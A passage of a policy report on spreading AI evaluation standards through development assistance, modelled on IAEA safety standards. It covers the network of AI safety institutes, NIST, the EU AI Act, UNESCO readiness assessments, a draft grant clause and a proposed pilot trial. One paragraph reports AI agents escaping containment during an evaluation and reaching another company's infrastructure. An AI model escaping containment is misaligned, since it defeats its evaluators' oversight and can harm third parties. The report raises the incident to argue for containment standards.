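A government worried about biological weapons or automated hacking would want several of these more than a multiple-choice test. The Singapore–Korea comparison also falls outside the guidance, because it tested agents. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will work on agents next.

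Individual institutes have also written about the open questions. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* argues that a test has to reflect the setting in which people will use the system. The French institute advises testers with little money to work out first which decision the result will inform. The Canadian institute favors as much openness as possible, but would withhold the test questions on chemical, biological and cyber threats. That exception is reasonable, because the questions could help an attacker and companies could train their models on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the tests that matter most.

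### Standards bodies and European law

The Network's guidance, the only finished international text, repeatedly refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, a more detailed American document on automated tests. NIST published that document as a draft for voluntary use and took comments until 31 March 2026. Because the Network cites the draft, its guidance depends partly on a document that is not final.

NIST also contributes to formal standards bodies. Members of its AI consortium, which it recently reorganised and reopened to new members, write "zero drafts" on testing, which are early versions of standards that NIST will submit to the private-sector process. The main international committee in that process is SC 42, run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its best-known text, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), sets requirements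 for how an organisation manages its AI work. An auditor can certify a company against it without testing any models, so a certificate shows little about what the company's models can do.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. It counts models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as carrying systemic risk, as Scholefield and colleagues note. The act does not contain the protocols, but a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 fills part of this gap, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the act. The Network notes that the code's chapter on safety and security requires an evaluation's score to reflect the model and not a flaw in the test, to hold outside the test, and to be reproducible by another tester.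 The results from Singapore and Korea suggest that reproducibility will be hard to achieve in evaluations of agents.

| Text | Stage | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance of the Network | Finished, July 2026 | Nobody |
| AI 800-2, from NIST | Draft, for comment until 31 March 2026 | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Finished, 2023 | Companies that accept it, for example in a contract |
| EU AI Act | Law | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU |
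| EU code of practice | Finished, July 2025 | Nobody directly, but signatories use it to show compliance with the act |

In 2025 Scholefield and colleagues described evaluation as an immature science and quoted the British institute's view that its tests could not certify a system as safe. The guidance has since made the routine parts of evaluation more uniform, but it does not treat a good score as certification of safety, and it leaves the interpretation of results to others.

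### UNESCO's readiness assessments

None of these bodies sends experts to help a country write its AI rules, though UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, does something close. Its member states adopted the non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. It sets out principles for governments but contains no method for running an evaluation.

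UNESCO spreads the Recommendation through the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), which resembles the IAEA's self-assessment questions but covers a whole society instead of one regulator. According to UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology*, staff turned the Recommendation's subjects into concrete indicators with guidance from a group of experts. The indicators cover a country's laws, society and culture, economy, science and education, and technology. The method also specifies which national bodies should take part and divides the work between them and UNESCO. UNESCO says that member states asked for a tool to identify where they stand at a given moment because their institutions and capacities differ so much.

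Chile's assessment took about a year. UNESCO worked with the government and a consultancy, and the report recommended ways to update the national AI policy and develop institutions to govern AI. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, was a partner in this work and in similar projects in Brazil, Senegal and Morocco. The foundation also supported India's assessment, which UNESCO carried out with the government's IndiaAI Mission and the law firm Ikigai Law, and launched in New Delhi on 16 February 2026 (UNESCO (2026)). The team consulted more than 600 people and organisations, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026).

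In 2024 UNESCO counted more than fifty countries as taking part in its AI readiness assessments, whether or not they had finished. Completed assessments can take a long time to appear. The Maldives was the first country in South Asia to complete and publish one, and its report found problems with infrastructure, regulation and education (plus.mv's *Maldives First in South Asia to Complete UNESCO AI Readiness Assessment*).

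It is much harder to say which laws resulted from these assessments. Most of the visible results are reports, recommendations and plans. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* describes how the national AI agency worked with UNESCO on an assessment that supports the country's plan for ethical AI. But El Salvador already had the data protection and cybersecurity laws noted in the assessment, so the assessment cannot have caused them. Cambodia's report, listed in the OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), describes legislation that the government was already preparing. An assessment could have improved these drafts or helped officials defend them, but there is little evidence that it affected the law.

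The RAM also assesses countries and does not test AI systems. UNESCO's companion tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment, covers particular AI projects and their likely effects on people. It is closer to an AI evaluation, but a team can complete it without measuring what the model can do.

Like UNESCO, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) conducts national AI assessments. It completed 26 between 2024 and 2026 and had ten more under way, according to UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026). It conducts them in response to government requests and its own country priorities. A small ministry could host both a UNESCO and a UNDP assessment of the same institutions and have two sets of recommendations to follow.

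### United Nations funding and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations has also addressed funding and training for AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) lists the main steps. The General Assembly passed a resolution on international cooperation to build countries' AI capacity, and the Secretary-General then reported on "innovative voluntary financing options" for it. Another resolution created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an international meeting for governments, companies, academics and civil society.

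The panel's 40 researchers published their first assessment on 1 July 2026, a few days before the first Dialogue met in Geneva. On the same day, Rebecca Finlay, who was to co-lead one of the Dialogue's sessions, argued in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026) that governments were making AI policy without agreed measurements. She compared this to regulating road safety without speed limits or crash tests, and proposed linking the Network's institutes to the panel so that more countries would have a say in what testers measure and how. This would bring evaluation directly into the United Nations process, although the Dialogue is a forum for discussion and could not make any method binding.

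Finlay also heads Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with more than 150 member organisations. During the Dialogue, it announced a public Global AI Progress Hub, due to open in spring 2027, where organisations will record what they are doing about responsible AI, and an annual report that will assess the entries. Partnership on AI presents these projects as a global standard for assessing whether AI systems are ethical, safe and trustworthy, but as described they track what organisations do and include no method for testing a model.

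## Whether assistance could spread AI evaluation standards without a treaty

Politicians, companies and researchers have proposed an "IAEA for AI" since mid-2023. Much of the debate is about inspecting data centres, which would resemble the IAEA's checks against military use more than its work on safety standards. The case for standards has to be made separately, because a body can write and spread them without inspecting anyone.

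### What supporters and critics say about standards

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) of the University of Cambridge proposes an International AI Agency that would write standards for the most capable models, monitor compliance and widen access to AI. He expects the standards to grow out of the work of government AI safety institutes. He argues that the steps for evaluating a particular risk would become a standard if the institutes agreed on them and put them into their own countries' rules. He compares these steps to IAEA safeguards, but IAEA safety standards are a closer match because states can adopt them without accepting inspectors.

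*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) pairs standards with "implementation support", which comes closest to the IAEA's assistance. International standards would save national regulators the work of finding out which safety rules they need, and would put some pressure on governments to adopt those standards. Support would then help countries meet them and keep access to AI that they might otherwise lose because of weak regulation.

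Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an International AI Organisation that would certify whole states. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. This would put more pressure on governments than assistance does, and the countries with the fewest experts would probably be the last to qualify.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that AI may need an institution to set common technical standards, and named the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union as examples (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He also wanted states to consider a framework convention, a broad treaty to which they would add detail later.

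*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and found that most analyses of an IAEA for AI stress its limits. Akash Wasil points to the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement. Simon Chesterman argues that software is harder to control than nuclear material and that governments do not agree about the risks of AI the way they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Others object that AI develops faster than institutions can respond, or that private companies lead its development. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick think copying any single institution would be a mistake.

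The objections about enforcement and software count mainly against inspections, but those about speed and disagreement also apply to standards. Belfield replies to the objection about disagreement that evaluations will produce evidence about how dangerous models are. This is a little circular, since governments have to agree on what to test before they can have the evidence. But it is much easier for them to agree on how to report a test than on how dangerous AI is. The Network published common guidance even though its ten members have quite different policies on AI.

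### A clause for a grant of computing power

The IAEA could attach its standards to cancer machines because health ministries wanted the machines. Computing power is the obvious equivalent for AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, and that China has about 15 percent. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer GPUs.

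Funders are already discussing help of this kind. Participants at a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026 proposed shared regional pools of GPUs, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has proposed a global fund for AI capacity-building, and a UN-supported network for this work has 27 centres in five regions, as reported in WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). A contract for time on a regional pool could include this hypothetical clause:

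> The Government shall apply the Evaluation Standards, as revised from time to time, to any AI system that it trains, adapts or runs with the computing power or funds supplied under this Agreement. It shall evaluate the system before first use and after each substantial change, and shall publish a report stating which edition of the Standards it applied. A revision shall apply only to evaluations that begin more than six months after its publication.

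The first sentence of this clause follows the safety clause in the IAEA's assistance agreement, including its reference to the standards as revised over time. The rest deals with problems that are worse for AI. Evaluation standards would probably change more often than dose limits, and a ministry with two testers could not switch methods halfway through a test, so the clause provides for notice of changes. It also requires the report to name the edition used, because readers could not otherwise compare results from different years.

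The clause would cover less than it seems to. The examples are invented:

| Situation | Does the clause apply? |
|---|---|
| The health ministry uses the pool to adapt a freely downloadable model to answer patients' questions | Yes, before any patient uses it |
| The ministry gives a copy of the adapted model to a private hospital | The ministry must have evaluated it, but the hospital has no duty |
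| A university uses part of the ministry's time on the pool | Only if the ministry's contract with the university passes the duty on |
| The tax office buys a foreign company's chatbot from its own budget | No |
| A foreign company trained the original model | The company is not a party and has no duty |

The second row has no good nuclear parallel, because a cobalt unit stays in one hospital, while a ministry can copy a model for almost nothing. No one could check compliance with a duty that applied to every copy. Requiring the ministry to send its evaluation report with each copy would be more practical, so that the receiving hospital at least knows which languages and tasks the ministry tested.

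Enforcement could be easier than it was for the IAEA, because a pool supplies computing time every day and can stop supplying it. It should withhold time only from new projects, because cutting off a system that a hospital already relies on could harm patients. A ministry could still avoid the clause by running its sensitive projects on its own servers and using the pool only for harmless ones.

Evaluations can be dangerous, so the clause should also cover how a government isolates a system during a test. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes how OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation in July 2026 and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October about 400 scientists called for an international body to set containment standards for advanced AI systems with cyber capabilities, according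 to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A grant that pays for tests of agents helps create this hazard, much as IAEA assistance to a reactor helps create a radiation hazard, so the funder has the same reason as the IAEA to attach conditions.

### What a model provision would say

The grant clause would leave the tax office's chatbot alone, so a country that wanted to cover it would need a rule of its own. A model text for national regulations might read:

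> 1. No public body may put a [designated AI system] into use until the [regulatory body] has received an evaluation report on it.
> 2. The report must state the decision the evaluation is to inform, the version of the system, the abilities and failures tested, the reasons for choosing the tests, the number of runs, how unfinished runs were treated, the margin of error and whether safeguards were on.
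> 3. The evaluator must test the system in the languages of the people who will use it.
> 4. The [regulatory body] must publish a list of tests it considers out of date and review the list every [six] months.

The provision requires disclosure rather than a passing score, because AI evaluation has no counterpart to the 20-millisievert limit that a drafter could put in the brackets. Disclosure is a weaker requirement, but a law that treated a score as proof of safety would mislead people, since evaluators do not claim that their tests can certify a system as safe.

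The most important blank is "designated AI system". A ministry could define the term to exclude its own systems, much as a health ministry could use the IAEA's model act to keep control of the inspectors who check its hospitals. The model text should therefore suggest a default, such as any system that affects medical treatment, welfare payments or police work.

The provision would give a small country little power over a foreign seller. The country's evaluators would usually have only the public version of a model, with safeguards on. Scholefield and colleagues cite Marta Ziosi and others, who argue that institutes should recognise one another's results because they may be able to run tests that need deep access only on models from their own jurisdiction. An assisted country could then accept a British or Korean report on a model and test it only for its own uses.

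Foreign institutes can also lose access to a model. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic, an American AI company, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, Biometric Update reports. A foreign institute testing either model would have had to stop.

### Who the reviewers would be

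The IAEA can fill a review team with senior regulators from dozens of countries. Few countries have professional AI evaluators, and most of those who work for governments are probably in the Network's ten members. Kenya is the only African member, and none is from Latin America or the Caribbean. If the Network supplied the teams, mostly rich countries would review mostly poor ones, and the reviewed countries would rarely serve as reviewers.

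Regional bodies could eventually correct this. Ziosi and others recommend regional institutes for states that lack their own. Gomes proposes regional authorities under organisations such as the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations or Mercosur, which would check compliance, settle disputes and adapt standards to local law. His proposal concerns safeguards built into chips, but the same bodies could assemble reviewers. Staff from an institute in Nairobi might review Ghana's evaluations one year and receive Ghanaian reviewers the next.

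AI reviewers could also rerun an evaluation using its report and logs, whereas nuclear reviewers watching an inspector at work in a hospital can only judge what they see. A different result would not prove that the country had done bad work, since the Singaporean and Korean institutes got completion rates 23 points apart for the same model. Reviewers would first have to find out whether the gap came from a mistake or from a difference between the two testing systems.

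Conflicts of interest would be harder to avoid than in nuclear reviews, because so few countries build the models that others buy. The American member of the Network has a mandate to promote American interests there. A simple rule would exclude experts from a seller's home country from teams that review evaluations of the seller's product.

### Frontier developers are in states that need no help

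The United States and China have roughly nine-tenths of the computing power in Gomes's figures, and neither would need a grant from a regional pool. The clause would mostly bind governments that use AI and would seldom reach the companies that build the most capable models. The IAEA's clause also does not reach the leading nuclear states, but this matters less because a badly run cobalt unit mainly harms people near it, while a dangerous model can cause harm far from the laboratory that built it. No assistance clause would have covered the incidents that Biometric Update lists, which all happened during testing, before the systems reached customers.

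Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which states without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips. This could reach countries too rich to need grants. But it is an export control, so the states that supply the chips would have to agree to it. It would not constrain the United States without US consent.

A better reply is that many failures begin with the user. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten specially designed examples and less than $0.20 of computing undermined a commercial model's safety training. A ministry that adapts a model to its own records might accidentally weaken the model's safeguards, and the developer's evaluation of the original model would not reveal this. The Network's joint exercise found that performance also varies by language, and developers have little commercial reason to test thoroughly in Kiswahili.

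The objection therefore holds for the gravest risks, such as agents that escape control or models that help someone build a weapon. For those, the law of the few countries where the developers work matters much more than any assistance. The objection does not hold when a health ministry's chatbot gives dangerous advice in a language in which nobody tested it.

### Who could attach the condition

Article III.A.6 of the IAEA's Statute lets the agency both write standards and apply them to whatever it supplies. No organisation has a similar mandate for AI. The Network writes guidance but provides no computing power, and the fund that Guterres proposed would provide money but has no evaluation standard.

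However, a funder can put a condition in its own contract without a treaty. The World Bank, which did not write the IAEA's standards, makes alignment with them a condition of its nuclear support. A development bank or a foundation could do the same with the Network's guidance, and a country would accept the condition by signing the grant agreement.

This would make the standards less coherent. If three funders named three different standards, a small ministry would have to evaluate the same chatbot three times. The standards would also be less legitimate, because most countries that would receive AI grants have no seat in the Network, while every IAEA member state can nominate someone to the agency's standards committees. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Kristina Fort argues that the institutes could write standards faster than the formal international standards bodies, even if governments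 see them as less legitimate.

The political process might produce a mandate later. At Bridgetown, Guterres asked governments to agree on a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. His successor will decide how hard to press for it, because he leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The summit itself sought common principles and methods that states could adapt to their own systems, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. It did not seek a treaty, and its approach would suit a voluntary evaluation standard quite well.

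A new agency with the IAEA's combined powers would still need a treaty like the Statute. Contracts between funders and governments could start sooner, but each would last only as long as its funder kept paying.

### Tests that wear out

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, lasted 14 months as a useful test of leading AI models. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected edition with 43 problems in this tier, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected edition and then solved the last problem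 that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between leading models.

The two scores come from different editions of the test, so the rise is not exact, but corrections could explain only a small part of it. The IAEA's guide on leadership and safety culture took nearly two years to go from its first committee review to publication. A standard that had named FrontierMath Tier 4 at the start of such a process would have been out of date before anyone could apply it. A country that copied the test into a regulation could have been stuck with it for another ten years, and if it had copied the first edition, it would have copied the errors too.

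A ministry would have no reason to use this mathematics test, because it does not measure safety. But tests of dangerous abilities can also stop distinguishing between models, with worse consequences. A test of hacking skill can reassure a government only while some models fail it. Once every strong model passes, the government can no longer use it to identify which ones are dangerous.

For this reason, a standard should set the method and leave the choice of tests open. Duties to state the purpose in advance, keep some questions unseen, repeat runs, count unfinished runs and publish logs would have worked equally well in July 2025 and September 2026. A technical group could keep a separate list of suitable tests and revise it every few months without reopening the standard. The IAEA similarly separates requirements from guides, but it revises its guides far too slowly for them to be a model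 for such a list.

Leaving the choice of test open creates a loophole, because a ministry could pick an easy one. A standard could narrow this loophole by requiring the evaluator to report the best known score on each test beside the system's own. A reader would then see that a score of 96 percent means little when most models score 98. An old test can still be useful for a small model that a hospital runs on its own servers, since it may be years behind the leading models.

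Methods also become outdated, though more slowly. For example, the Network's first guidance still has to be extended to agents. So the moving reference is worth keeping even with a stable core of methods.

### Spreading a poor standard

The IAEA's standards rest on decades of radiation research, yet the old limit for the lens of the eye turned out to be far too high. AI evaluation methods have a much shorter record. If a method were wrong, a moving reference would put the error into effect in every country with a grant on the same day. The correction would take effect just as quickly, so the damage would depend mostly on how long the error went unnoticed.

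Using the same software everywhere could make errors harder to notice. Singapore and Korea found their 23-point gap because they had built separate software. If both had used one approved package, their results would have agreed, and they would not have learned how much the package affected the result. A good standard would therefore make everyone report in the same way without making them use the same software, and it would require two independent systems for the most important evaluations.

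A sound standard can also do harm if people trust it too much. A minister may take a report with all the right headings as proof that the system is safe. Countries with nuclear laws but few inspectors had a similar problem, and the Bridgetown figures suggest it could be worse for AI. According to Mediafax, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said high-income countries have about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six. A tester in a poorer country might find a serious fault and have nobody to report it to.

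Because evaluation methods are still imperfect, it makes sense to begin with reporting duties, which do little damage if they are badly designed, and to postpone pass marks. Assistance should not wait for a perfect method, because ministries are adopting AI systems now and many of them probably do no structured testing.

### Conditions and a first trial

Assistance could spread evaluation standards if several things were true that are not true yet:

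- Funders name the same standard in their contracts.
- Countries that receive grants can join the committees that write it, and someone pays for their travel.
- Each grant pays the salaries of local evaluators for several years, as well as for computing power.
- Future grants depend on the evaluations that a country carried out under earlier ones. The IAEA's advice had little effect on many countries until it added a condition of this kind.
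- Developers give evaluators enough access to test a model properly, or give it to an institute whose results other countries accept.

Money and a shared text could settle the first four. The last is the hardest to arrange through assistance because it depends on companies and their home governments.

A regional computing pool could test the idea cheaply. Suppose twelve governments ask for computing time, each for five projects. All twelve get the time and the same basic training. Six, chosen by lottery, also start with the clause, help with drafting and a paid evaluator, and the other six receive these a year later. The delay is easier to defend here than it would have been for unguarded radioactive sources, because these governments would otherwise have no clause at all.

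The trial should measure what officials do and not only what they sign:

| Measure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of projects with an evaluation report before first use | Whether governments comply with the clause |
| Share of evaluations that a second team can repeat from the report | Whether the reports are good enough to check |
| Number of systems that a ministry changed or dropped after an evaluation | Whether anyone acts on the results |
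| Evaluations of systems that the grant did not pay for | Whether the practice spreads beyond the clause |
| Evaluations in the year after the funding ends | Whether the practice lasts without the money |

The fourth measure matters most for the comparison with the IAEA, whose clause also covered only assisted operations. Researchers would need to collect all these figures before the trial starts so that they could measure its effect, which nobody can do for the IAEA's Model Project.

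A trial in twelve countries could detect only a large effect. If 70 percent of the 30 projects under the clause had a report, compared with 30 percent of the other 30, the 40-point difference would have a margin of error of about 23 points if the projects were independent. The true margin would be wider, because the five projects in each country share a ministry and often the same staff. A 40-point difference would justify a larger trial, but a 10-point difference could easily be chance.
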